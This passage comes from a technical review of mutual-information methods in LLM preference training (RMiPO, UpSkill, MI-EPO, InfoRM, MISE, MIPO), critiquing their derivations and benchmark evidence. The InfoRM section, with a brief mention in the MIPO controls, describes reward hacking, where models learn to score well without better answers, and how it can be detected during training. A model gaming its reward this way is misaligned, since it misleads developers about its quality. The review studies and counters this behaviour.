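$$\gamma = 0.3 + 1.3\,e^{-\max(0,\,\Delta\text{pmi})}, \qquad \Delta\text{pmi} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}$$

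The denominators are the model's probabilities for the responses without any prompt. If the chosen response is no more closely tied to the prompt than the rejected one, the margin is 1.6. It falls to 0.78 when the difference is 1 nat and to 0.36 when it is 3 nats. Training continues longer on pairs with a larger margin. For example, if $\Delta R$ is 1, the pair's weight is 0.65 with a margin of 1.6 and 0.33 with a margin of 0.3.

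Liao and colleagues treat the margin as fixed when they derive the gradient, so their analysis doesn't involve training the model to raise the mutual information. The preference label still determines which response becomes more likely.

Mutual information was chosen because a raw log probability also reflects how common a response is in general. This problem once led dialogue systems to answer "I don't know".

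They found that the margins after training clustered around 0.4 for Mistral and 1.4 for Llama, close to the best fixed values for SimPO. By their formula, a margin of 1.4 corresponds to a difference of only 0.17 nats. This is surprisingly small for complete answers, which can differ by many nats. The code may average over tokens, although they say they use the probability of the full sequence.

In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, RMiPO's length-corrected win rate was 49.1%, compared with 44.7% for SimPO and 40.3% for DPO. SimPER, which has no margin or $\beta$ to tune, reached 48.5%. RMiPO had the highest corrected win rate on two of the four models (two Mistral and two Llama), leading by at most 0.6 points. On six other benchmarks, its average score was higher than the next best method's by 0.9 points for Mistral and 0.3 points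 for Llama.

Liao and colleagues also tested the effect of the changing margin by restricting it to between 1.0 and 1.2, so that it was almost the same for every pair. Llama's win rate was still 47.5%, so most of the improvement over SimPO remained when the mutual information had almost no influence. Letting the margin vary from 0 to 2 raised the win rate to 50.4%, so adapting it may help by a few points.

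RMiPO took 6.75 hours to train on four GPUs, compared with 6.17 for SimPO and nearly 8 for DPO. It used 62% of the GPUs' memory at its peak, while DPO used 82%. RMiPO used less time and memory than DPO because, like SimPO, it has no reference model. Calculating the margins made it about 9% slower than SimPO. Developers may still save time overall if they no longer need to try several margins, though RMiPO's own limits of 0.3 and 1.6 come from the range that SimPO's developers searched.

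Liao and colleagues didn't test InfoPO or MIO, but their figures show that the AlpacaEval scores reported by Xiao and colleagues are raw win rates. Xiao and colleagues' baseline scores match Liao and colleagues' raw win rates rather than the length-corrected ones. InfoPO's lead over SimPO on AlpacaEval, 26.6% to 20.3% with Llama and 21.6% to 20.8% with Mistral, could therefore partly reflect longer answers.

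## Where else in alignment training has mutual information been used?

Researchers have also used mutual information between other pairs of variables. Some methods increase it and others limit it, and most still use a reward or labels from another source.

| Purpose | Variables | Aim | Reward or labels that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied attempts at a problem | Skill number and response | Raise | Automatic check of the answer |
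| Adjustable trade-offs between goals | Weights on the goals and response | Raise | A reward model for each goal |
| More influence for the user | User's actions and later outcomes | Raise | None |
| A reward model that ignores irrelevant features | Text and the reward model's internal representation of it | Limit | Preference labels |
| Feedback on each step of a task | Action and what happens afterwards | Limit, in theory | Task score and the model's own judgements |
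| Training labels without human judges | Each label and all the others | Raise a related quantity | Simple rules of logical consistency |

### Varied attempts at a problem

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can make a model's attempts too similar. This may be part of why Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook trained ones when both had many attempts. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep attempts varied by putting a skill number in the prompt, such as "Strategy 3". The numbers, usually 1 to 5, mean nothing at first, but training rewards the model for responses that reveal which number it was given. A user who wants five attempts then asks once with each number.

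The idea comes from skill discovery in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a set of distinct behaviours before it is given a task. A well-known example is *Diversity is All You Need* (2018) by Benjamin Eysenbach and others, which rewards an agent for reaching states that reveal which skill it is using. Eysenbach is also a co-author of *UpSkill*.

UpSkill's information reward for a response is a sum over its tokens:

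$$r_{\text{info}} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{\frac1N\sum_{z'}\pi(y_t\mid x,z',y_{<t})}$$

Here $z$ is the skill number, $N$ is the number of skills and $y_{<t}$ is the response up to that point. A token that is equally likely under every skill gets zero reward. With five skills, a token that only the current skill would produce gets a reward of $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats. GRPO then trains the model on this reward plus a reward for correct answers.

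Shah and colleagues describe the average of this reward as an estimate of the mutual information, but it is an upper bound. The formula treats all five skills as equally likely at every token, even after earlier tokens have revealed the skill. A response can therefore keep earning reward for clues that add no new information. The true mutual information can't exceed $\ln 5$, or about 1.61 nats, yet two of the Qwen runs logged an average of 8.05. That is five times the limit, so the logged value may instead be a sum over five skills that have each reached the maximum.

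The first test used a tiny transformer that had to combine two digits to make a third. After training with the correctness reward alone, it gave essentially the same answer on every attempt at a problem, so it solved 79.3% of problems whether it had one attempt (pass@1) or five (pass@5). Adding the information reward raised pass@5 to 89.7% but lowered pass@1 to 39.0%. Training from the same starting accuracy with an ordinary KL penalty and no information reward did better on both measures, with a pass@5 of 93–94% and a pass@1 of 91–92%.

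The main experiments used GSM8K, with 2,000 training problems and 500 test problems. The table shows pass@1 and pass@5 for the run with the best pass@5 in each condition:

| Model | Before training | Correctness reward | Correctness and information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.4 / 86.0 | 58.5 / 89.8 | 64.7 / 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0 / 90.4 | 84.2 / 93.2 | 78.0 / 94.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 31.2 / 70.4 | 36.2 / 75.6 | 20.4 / 60.6 |

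Qwen 7B solved 16 more problems in five attempts than with the correctness reward alone. Its single attempts also improved, so not all of the gain comes from variety. Llama solved only four more problems, and its single attempts were 6 points worse. Shah and colleagues report average gains of about 3 points for both models, but Llama's average is inflated by a weak comparison run that scored 87.6%, below the untrained model. The smallest model got worse on both measures. None of the three clearly benefited on HumanEval, a coding test they had not trained for.

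The information reward usually stayed low for a while, then rose sharply within about 250 training steps. Shah and colleagues tested checkpoints from before and after the jump in two runs, and found that more than 60% of the eventual improvement came during the jump. Training Qwen on the information reward alone raised pass@5 from 86.0% to 91.2% at a checkpoint saved before training collapsed. Each result is decent evidence that the information reward contributed to the gains.

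They also prove that mutual information bounds the improvement in pass@k from above and below. They assume that the skills, averaged together, behave like the original model, and that a skill whose responses differ from the original model's also has a different success rate.

The second assumption matters most. Suppose a model solves a problem on 20% of attempts, so its pass@5 is 67%. If training splits its behaviour into one skill that always works and four that never do, the average is still 20% but pass@5 rises to 100%. If the five skills instead produce answers in five different languages and each still succeeds 20% of the time, mutual information is at its maximum but pass@5 stays at 67%.

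In practice, one Qwen model's skills included answering in Spanish, Chinese and programming syntax. Shah and colleagues observe that differences between tokens often reflect formatting or paraphrasing rather than a different way of solving the problem. They also tried rewarding differences in meaning, measured with text embeddings, but training became unstable.

### Adjustable trade-offs between goals

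Some developers want a single model that users can adjust, for example to be more cautious or more helpful. One way to allow this is to put weights in the prompt, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. In a method called MO-ODPO, the model writes two responses with the same weights. A separate reward model for each goal picks the better response, and each goal's DPO loss counts in proportion to its weight.

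*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* reports that setting weights for objectives such as harmlessness gives users only loose control over a model's responses. Rewards varied a lot between responses written under the same weights and overlapped heavily between responses written under different weights, so asking for a more harmless answer didn't reliably produce one.

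The proposed method, MI-EPO, adds an objective for the mutual information between the weights and the response. To derive it, the paper introduces a variable $Z$ that picks one goal at random, with probability equal to its weight. Writing $W$ for the weights and $C_k$ for the verdict on goal $k$, the chain rule splits the total information into two parts:

$$I(Y;C_Z,W,Z\mid X) = I(Y;W\mid X) + \mathbb{E}_W\Big[\sum_k w_k\, I(Y;C_k\mid X,W=w)\Big]$$

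Choosing $Z$ adds no term of its own, because once you know the weights, the choice of goal gives no more information about the response. The first part is new, but for the second, MI-EPO reuses MO-ODPO's DPO losses, citing Xiao and colleagues' claim that DPO maximises this kind of information. As explained earlier, that claim doesn't hold for the responses a model goes on to write.

MI-EPO takes a response written under weights $w^+$, draws other weights $w^-$ at random, and scores the same response under both:

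$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta_w\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,w^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,w^+)} - \beta_w\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,w^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,w^-)}\right)$$

MI-EPO's loss compares one response under different weights, as SAMI does with two constitutions, but adds a reference model. It also blocks the gradient through the term for the right weights, to avoid overfitting to the model's own responses. The loss therefore makes a response less likely under the wrong weights without directly making it more likely under the right ones.

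The loss doesn't measure how good the response is. It also doesn't account for how similar the two sets of weights are, so it pushes the model to treat 0.50 and 0.52 differently, just as it does with 0.1 and 0.9. The model has to learn from the DPO losses which responses suit which weights.

The experiments used three measures. Hypervolume is the size of the region of reward combinations that the model's results match or beat. The weighted reward multiplies each reward by the weight the user asked for. The last measure is the spread of rewards under fixed weights, where lower is better. Each cell shows MO-ODPO followed by MI-EPO:

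| Model and goals | Hypervolume | Weighted reward | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B, helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.54 → 2.70 | 0.82 → 1.01 | 0.62 → 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B, same two goals | 1.68 → 1.98 | 0.64 → 0.68 | 0.57 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3 8B, with humour added | 3.12 → 5.84 | 0.27 → 0.35 | 0.47 → 0.44 |

The first hypervolume gain is 75%, although the paper's text gives it as 68.8%. MI-EPO becomes MO-ODPO when $\beta_w$ is zero, so comparing the two is a fairly direct test of the information term. But a model whose outputs didn't depend on the weights would also improve on the first two measures if it got better at everything. The paper's plots for Alpaca are better evidence of control, because they show that rewards under different weights overlap less and shift towards whichever goal has more weight.

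The paper lists only one reward model per goal, so the models that labelled the training pairs seem to have scored the test responses too. MI-EPO may therefore have learned some of the reward models' quirks, and scores from an independent judge would make the result more convincing.

### More influence for the user

The methods above use the mutual information between an instruction and the model's response. Empowerment instead measures how much a person's actions affect what happens next. It is usually defined as the largest mutual information the person could achieve between their actions and later outcomes. If four available actions reliably lead to four different outcomes, empowerment is $\ln 4 = 1.39$ nats. If all four lead to the same outcome, it is zero.

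*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this to coding assistants, whose suggestions often start well but then implement the wrong function. Its method, Empower, trains the assistant to increase the programmer's influence over future outcomes without inferring what the programmer wants or using human feedback. For example, if the next function could reasonably be any of four, an assistant that writes the routine code before it and then stops leaves the choice to the programmer, who might otherwise have to delete a wrong guess.

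Having more influence doesn't always benefit a user, however. Someone who only wants a finished program may be happy to give up choices they don't care about, but an assistant trained purely on empowerment isn't rewarded for making those choices for them.

### A reward model that keeps less information

In RLHF, a language model can learn to score well without giving better answers, which is known as reward hacking. For example, if people often preferred longer answers in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this in *InfoRM* by limiting how much information the reward model keeps about its input.

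InfoRM uses an information bottleneck, a standard technique for learning compact representations. The reward model first turns the text $X$ (here the prompt together with the responses) into an internal representation $S$, then predicts the preference label $L$ from $S$ alone. The objective is

$$\max\; I(S;L) - \lambda\, I(X;S\mid L)$$

The first term rewards information that predicts the label. The second penalises whatever else the representation retains about the text, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty.

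Neither term can be computed exactly, so training uses bounds. The first becomes the usual Bradley–Terry loss. For the second, the model describes each response by a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for every coordinate of the representation, and calculates the reward from a random draw. The penalty is the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution, which for each coordinate is

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\right)$$

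A coordinate with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every response incurs no penalty, but it carries no information. A mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 2.3 nats. Training keeps such a coordinate only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

The bottleneck should remove details that don't help predict the labels. It is less clear why it would remove a misleading feature such as length, which does help predict them, because the bottleneck can't distinguish a feature that people value from one that merely correlates with it in the training data. It may still help if the misleading features are weak predictors or take a lot of information to encode.

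In the first experiments, which were simulations, a larger reward model replaced the human judges. When Miao and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels and trained a language model against a standard reward model, its reward score kept rising while its true quality fell. With InfoRM, both kept rising. In tests with Vicuna 7B and real preference data, GPT-4 judged the InfoRM-trained model's answers to helpfulness queries better 54.5% of the time and the standard version's better 12.0% of the time; the rest were ties. Against a standard reward model combined with a KL penalty, InfoRM won 49.0% of the time and lost 19.5%.

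Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested four newer setups in a follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, and found that the bottleneck alone isn't always enough. On harmlessness queries with Qwen2.5 7B, InfoRM without a KL penalty won 29.7% of comparisons with the KL-penalised standard version and lost 37.8%. With Llama 3 8B, it also lost slightly more than it won. InfoRM still won easily on helpfulness with both models.

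The follow-up therefore adds its own penalty. Miao and colleagues had noticed that responses GPT-4 flagged as reward hacking tended to lie far from ordinary responses in InfoRM's internal representation. They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which in one dimension is the number of standard deviations from the mean and in more dimensions also accounts for correlations between coordinates. The penalty lowers the reward in proportion to this distance, measured from the responses the model gave before reinforcement learning.

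Unlike a KL penalty, the distance penalty allows very different wording as long as InfoRM represents the response as fairly typical. With Qwen, InfoRM with the distance penalty beat InfoRM with a KL penalty by 51.2% to 17.0% on helpfulness, but only by 31.6% to 27.5% on harmlessness. The distance penalty could also discourage responses that are unusual because they are very good.

Developers can also use the same distances to detect reward hacking during training. If the internal representations follow a normal distribution, a statistical test can flag any response at a distance that fewer than 1% of ordinary responses would reach. The share of flagged responses shows how severe the reward hacking is, which helps developers decide when to stop training. This is cheaper than asking people to judge new responses throughout training, but it will miss any hacking that InfoRM represents as similar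 to ordinary responses.

### Feedback on each step of a task

An agent cooking a meal in a text-based game may earn points for chopping a tomato but none for finding the knife. With so few rewards, it learns slowly which earlier actions helped. In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (2026), Yao, Huang and colleagues introduce MISE, a method in which the agent reviews the finished game and marks each of its own actions as useful (+1) or not (−1).

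Their theorem relates these hindsight rewards to mutual information. It imagines a proxy policy $\pi_P$, which starts from the reference model and favours actions that the hindsight judgement rewards. Because the proxy knows how the game turns out, it has an advantage over the real policy $\pi$, which sees only the past. Writing $a$ for the action, $h$ for the past and $f$ for the future, the theorem is

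$$\mathbb{E}_f\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_P(a\mid h,f)\,\|\,\pi(a\mid h))\big] = I_P(a;f\mid h) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_P(a\mid h)\,\|\,\pi(a\mid h))$$

Training is supposed to minimise the left side, and the mutual information term adds to it. This is the opposite of UpSkill and MI-EPO. Yao and colleagues interpret the term as teaching the agent to choose well without needing to know the future.

The algebra is correct, but that interpretation isn't. The subscript $P$ means that the information is measured under the proxy policy, so the term doesn't contain $\pi$, and training can't change it if the proxy is fixed. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one where a knife is useful and one where a pan is. The proxy picks the right tool 90% of the time, which gives 0.368 nats. The real policy can't know which future is coming, so the best it can do is copy the proxy's average and pick each tool half the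 time. The second term is then zero, but the 0.368 nats remain because they measure what the agent loses by not seeing the future.

The link to rewards also has a gap. Yao and colleagues prove that maximising the hindsight reward with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_P)$, but the theorem decomposes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_P\,\|\,\pi)$. As with InfoPO, swapping the arguments of the KL divergence gives a different objective.

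The practical part of the method doesn't depend on the theorem. Models are biased judges of their own actions. Llama 3 8B, for example, approved of checking its inventory 81% of the time, although this rarely gets a meal cooked. MISE therefore adds a calibration reward based on the gap $d$ between the share of actions that the agent approves of and the share of the available points that it earned:

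$$r_C = 2\,\mathrm{clip}(1.2 - 2d,\,0,\,1) - 1$$

Here, clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. An agent that earns 70% of the points and approves of 65% of its actions gets the full reward of +1. If it approves of only 35%, it gets 0, and if the gap is 60 percentage points or more, it gets −1. This discourages overconfidence but doesn't check whether the agent approved of the right actions. The share of useful actions also needn't match the share of points, since one careless mistake can ruin an otherwise sensible game.

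Calibration helped anyway. On the cooking game, Llama 3 8B's success rates on new games were:

| Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 17.2% |
| Game rewards only | 27.9% | 24.5% |
| Game rewards and self-evaluation | 28.5% | 25.6% |
| MISE, with calibration | 34.7% | 28.9% |

Self-evaluation without calibration added about a point, and calibration added another 6 points on validation and 3 on the test. Inventory checks grew from 8.5% of the agent's actions to 24.3% without calibration, but only to 14.3% with it. The agent's judgements agreed with human labels 72.3% of the time with calibration and 65.9% without it. None of the rewards in MISE contains a mutual information term, so these results support calibrated self-evaluation rather than the information theory behind it.

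### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label its own training data, such as by marking claims as true or false. They look for labels with high mutual predictability, which means that the model can guess any one label after seeing all the others. The score is

$$\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples})$$

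where $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ is its label. If the labels follow a concept that the model understands, such as truth, each one makes the others easier to guess.

Mutual information, like mutual predictability, measures how well one thing predicts another, but it subtracts what you could have predicted anyway. Suppose a model labels 100 claims, half of them true, and can guess each label with 90% probability from the rest. The mutual predictability score is $100\ln0.9 = -10.5$. If the model instead marks every claim as true, it may guess each label with 99% probability, which gives a better score of −1.0. Subtracting the log of how common each label is leaves the sensible labels with an average of $\ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$ nats and the identical labels with nothing, because a label that never varies has no entropy.

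Wen and colleagues rule out identical labels in another way, by penalising contradictions. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be correct, and if response A is better than B, then B can't be better than A. When they removed these rules, the search almost always ended with identical labels on preference data, but rarely did on questions about common misconceptions.

The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps any change that improves the score, and occasionally one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. A model fine-tuned on the finished labels had these accuracies on new examples:

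| Task | Model's own labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from one person each) |

These results are impressive for a method without human labels, and they held up in a more realistic setting. Wen and colleagues used the method to label 5,000 response pairs, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so people might not judge the two assistants to be equally good.

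Like SAMI, the method can only bring out concepts that the model already has and connects with the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked Llama 70B to label which of two poems was better. The labels matched that person's preferences no more often than chance.

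## How much of the reported gain comes from mutual information?

MIPO raised small models' scores without preference labels. Its derivation shows that the loss rewards mutual information, but the gains could have other causes. Preference training can also change a model's confidence and the length and formatting of its answers, and each of these changes can raise a score. Nam and colleagues ran several controls that help separate these effects.

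### Training on the same answers without the contrast

One control is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. The fairest comparison is with reshuffled MIPO, which uses the same texts and adds only the pairing. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points, relative to personalised prompting for the three personalisation datasets and to the untrained model for the four mathematics and multiple-choice benchmarks.

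| Model | Personalisation: fine-tuning | Personalisation: reshuffled MIPO | Mathematics and multiple choice: fine-tuning | Mathematics and multiple choice: reshuffled MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.9 | +6.9 | −2.2 | +7.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +5.0 | +6.8 | −3.3 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −2.2 | +7.2 | −5.7 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.8 | +3.2 | −1.2 | +1.2 |

Reshuffled MIPO did better than fine-tuning alone in all eight comparisons, so extra training on these prompts and answers can't explain most of the gains. The exception is Llama 3B on personalisation, where fine-tuning alone produced 5.0 of the 6.8 points.

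Fine-tuning is a low bar, though. If the chosen responses are ordinary samples from the model, the first step of fine-tuning does nothing on average, because at the start $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 0$$

The model already gives these answers at the right rates, so fine-tuning on them can add only noise and overfitting. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's score on ARC-Easy from 79% to 66%. It also lowered Llama 1B's average from 37.7% to 33.1%, even when the training answers had been revised using the correct solutions. MIPO's improvement over the untrained model is therefore a better measure of its benefit than its lead over fine-tuning.

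### Gibberish and extra negatives

In another control, Nam and colleagues replaced the rejected responses with random strings of letters and digits. They also tried several rejected responses per chosen one, each written for a different random user. These are win rates on Multifaceted Bench:

| Model | Prompting only | Random strings | 1 random user | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.8 | 79.8 | 89.7 | 89.3 | 91.7 | 94.1 |
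| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.3 | 90.5 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 34.5 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.1 | 64.3 | 70.6 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 78.6 |

Using random strings as the rejected responses raised scores by about 1 point on average, compared with 11 points for using a single answer written for another user. An obvious difference between chosen and rejected responses is therefore not enough to produce the larger gain. But a model can satisfy the loss with random strings by making gibberish less likely, which hardly affects how it writes English. A stricter control would use fluent rejected answers that are worse but just as well suited to the user, such as a smaller model's answers to the same prompt and context.

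Going from one negative to ten raised the average from 77.8% to 80.8%. Nam and colleagues attribute this to a tighter bound on the mutual information, but ten negatives also mean more training. If each negative forms its own pair, one pass through the data takes 9,000 steps instead of 900, and the bound still can't exceed $\log 2$ because every comparison has only two candidates. The kind of negative also mattered more than the number. Qwen2.5 1.5B reached 74.6% with a single negative written without any user context, compared with 58.3% with negatives from ten random users.

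### Pairs that only the context can separate

The best evidence that mutual information contributes to the gain comes from the random-context version of MIPO. An answer written for one user can be the chosen response in one pair and the rejected response in another. If contexts and prompts are independent, chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution of lengths, formats and quality, so the model can reduce the loss below chance level only by using the user's context.

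This version beat prompting by an average of 9.8 points across the four smaller models, and the missing-context version beat prompting by 13.6. (Both averages include the PRISM scores that may be a copying error.) But missing-context pairs can also differ in style, because answers written with a user's preferences in view may be longer or have more headings.

In their revised paper, Nam and colleagues also test SAMI's full two-way loss, which contrasts contexts without using DPO. Its average score was within half a point of MIPO's for both Llama models and Qwen2.5 7B, but 1.2 points lower on Qwen2.5 3B and 5.2 points lower on Qwen2.5 1.5B. The similar results suggest that the contrast between users matters more than the details of DPO.

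Using reinforcement learning to raise pointwise mutual information under the model being trained, with no other task reward, lowered the win rate by about 2 points on average across the five models. Nam and colleagues suspect reward hacking. These baselines need checking, because two of the Community Alignment results for Llama 3B, including the standard deviations, are identical to those for Qwen2.5 3B.

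### Is a quality gap enough?

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that doesn't involve mutual information. They argue that preference training can improve a model whenever the chosen responses are consistently better than the rejected ones, even if the model could already write better answers than either.

The simplest experiment used bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 per answer, and fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. But DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, so that nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. DPO had learned the direction of the difference and pushed the number of headings in that direction, far beyond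 anything in the data.

A second experiment is closer to MIPO. Training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning it on its own answers instead lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered the average to 63.2. In a larger test, Geng and colleagues trained an 8B model to prefer answers from Qwen2.5 3B to answers from Qwen2.5 1.5B. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with preference data built from much stronger models and GPT-4o's judgements.

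MIPO's general version fits this account well. An answer to the right question is almost always better than an answer to a different one, so its pairs have a large and consistent quality gap. Under both explanations, the model should learn to stick more closely to the question. Geng and colleagues found that gains stopped growing once the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point quality scale, so making the pairs even easier to tell apart may not help.

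The quality-gap account fits random contexts less easily, because the rejected answer may be excellent for somebody else. The two answers differ consistently only in how well they suit this user. That difference is exactly what conditional mutual information measures, though it could also be called a gap in quality. The personalisation results therefore support the information account more strongly than the mathematics results do.

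### Format and confidence

Nam and colleagues report that Llama 3.2 1B solved 22% of GSM8K problems before training and 29.5% after. Geng and colleagues report 44.4% for the same untrained model, and Nam and colleagues say they took their eight worked examples from that paper. Nam and colleagues tested on 200 problems, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, far too small to explain the difference. Prompting or answer extraction is a more likely cause, since the models had to put the final number after a particular marker. The trained model may have recovered some of the accuracy that the evaluation had missed.

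Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement learning papers and found that most reported starting scores well below those from official or standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model was worse than the properly evaluated starting model.

MIPO does not directly reward using the answer format, because the rejected solutions use the same format. But the model could still have become better at finishing its solutions. Counting the answers without a readable final number, before and after training, would show how much this contributed.

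The other possibility is sharpening, in which training makes a model more confident in the answers it already considers most likely. For multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter, maximising mutual information is equivalent to sharpening. If the four letters are equally common overall, the reward is $\ln(4\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$, so a letter with a probability of 40% has a reward of 0.47 nats and one with a probability of 20% has −0.22. MIPO therefore favours the model's best guess, which helps when that guess is right.

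Written solutions are different because a solution that appears on only one problem gets the same reward however likely it is. If there are 5,000 equally common problems, its average probability across them is a 5,000th of its probability on that one, so its pointwise mutual information is $\ln 5{,}000 \approx 8.5$ nats. A common wrong solution and a rare correct one therefore get the same reward. If training makes the model favor one over the other more strongly, the cause is something other than the information objective.

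Sharpening can produce real gains, but average accuracy can hide losses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one study, models that rewarded themselves lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and newly solved only 0.7%, while their accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose. Nam and colleagues report average accuracy, so their results could include the same pattern.

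### Rewards that contain no information

Some models improve even when the reward is random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. They attribute the effect to clipping in GRPO, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability and can favour behaviour that is already likely, in this case reasoning by writing out code. The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

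In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the gains to memorised test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math 7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 also disappeared when they tested the starting model without a chat template.

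Later work suggests that memorisation doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report such gains in Llama and QwQ models too. They argue that clipping makes a model more confident but confidence alone doesn't improve its answers. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained two checkpoints of one OLMo 2 model on identical responses with identical random rewards, in 16 paired runs. The later checkpoint had begun training on more selective, task-focused data. When it wrote the responses, it gained 13.7 points on synthetic arithmetic and the earlier one gained 2.9. Gupta and Joshi regard the cause as unsettled. They note that 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model, and recommend random and format-only rewards as baselines.

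This makes the mathematics results for MIPO's Qwen models harder to interpret, but it is a weak explanation for the gains overall. The largest mathematics gain came from Llama 1B, and random rewards have worked less reliably on Llama models. Memorised answers also can't explain better personalisation. DPO doesn't use GRPO's clipping, so results from one method may not carry over to the other. Nam and colleagues don't report the equivalent control for MIPO, which would keep the same pairs but select the chosen response in each pair at random.

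### Rewarding likelihood alone

If these methods work because they subtract the average probability term $\log p(y)$, a reward without this term should do worse. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) tested such a reward, though not against MIPO. A separate, frozen model computes the log probability of every token in each response, and GRPO then trains the generator to write text to which that model assigns high probability. The reward does not penalise responses that are likely regardless of the prompt.

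The method still worked on small models. Six generators of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters beat their untrained versions in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons on 805 general prompts, averaged over two judges. On an OLMo model, the method won only 44.0% of comparisons against DPO, although Gorbett and Shirazi say that it matched DPO. The loss is modest but clear, since the standard error with 805 prompts is under 2 points.

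Their controls used Qwen2.5 0.5B and changed only the model that did the scoring:

| Scoring model | Win rate against the untrained generator |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B itself | 63.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 70.0% |

When Qwen2.5 0.5B scores its own answers, the reward is the first half of MIPO's, $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, without the second half, $-\log p_{\text{ref}}(y)$, apart from the token-by-token scoring. So a model can improve without labels or a mutual information term. The result with Gemma is probably better because the generator is learning from a more capable model, since the method trains it to write more like the scoring model.

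The subtraction may still be useful despite these results. Subtracting the average should help most when an answer must suit one user and nobody else, which general instruction following rarely requires. Training the same model separately with each reward, on the same prompts, would measure what the subtraction adds.

### Small tests and lenient judges

At a win rate of 75%, the standard error on Multifaceted Bench's 84 test items is 4.7 points. The error ranges that Nam and colleagues report come from repeating the training with three random seeds, so they don't include the uncertainty from the small number of test items. The 35-point gain for Qwen2.5 1.5B on Multifaceted Bench is far too large to be chance, but many of the smaller differences between methods could be.

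Some test instructions may also appear in the training data. Nam and colleagues made four items from each Multifaceted Bench case, all with the same instruction. Unless they kept all four in the same split, most of the 84 test items share an instruction with the training data.

The score reported for each personalisation dataset is also that of MIPO's best version on that dataset, which favours MIPO over baselines that had one version. The effect is small, since using missing contexts throughout would lower the averages by less than a point. The caption for the mathematics results mentions the same selection, but the numbers for the four smaller models all come from the reshuffled version, even where random prompts did slightly better.

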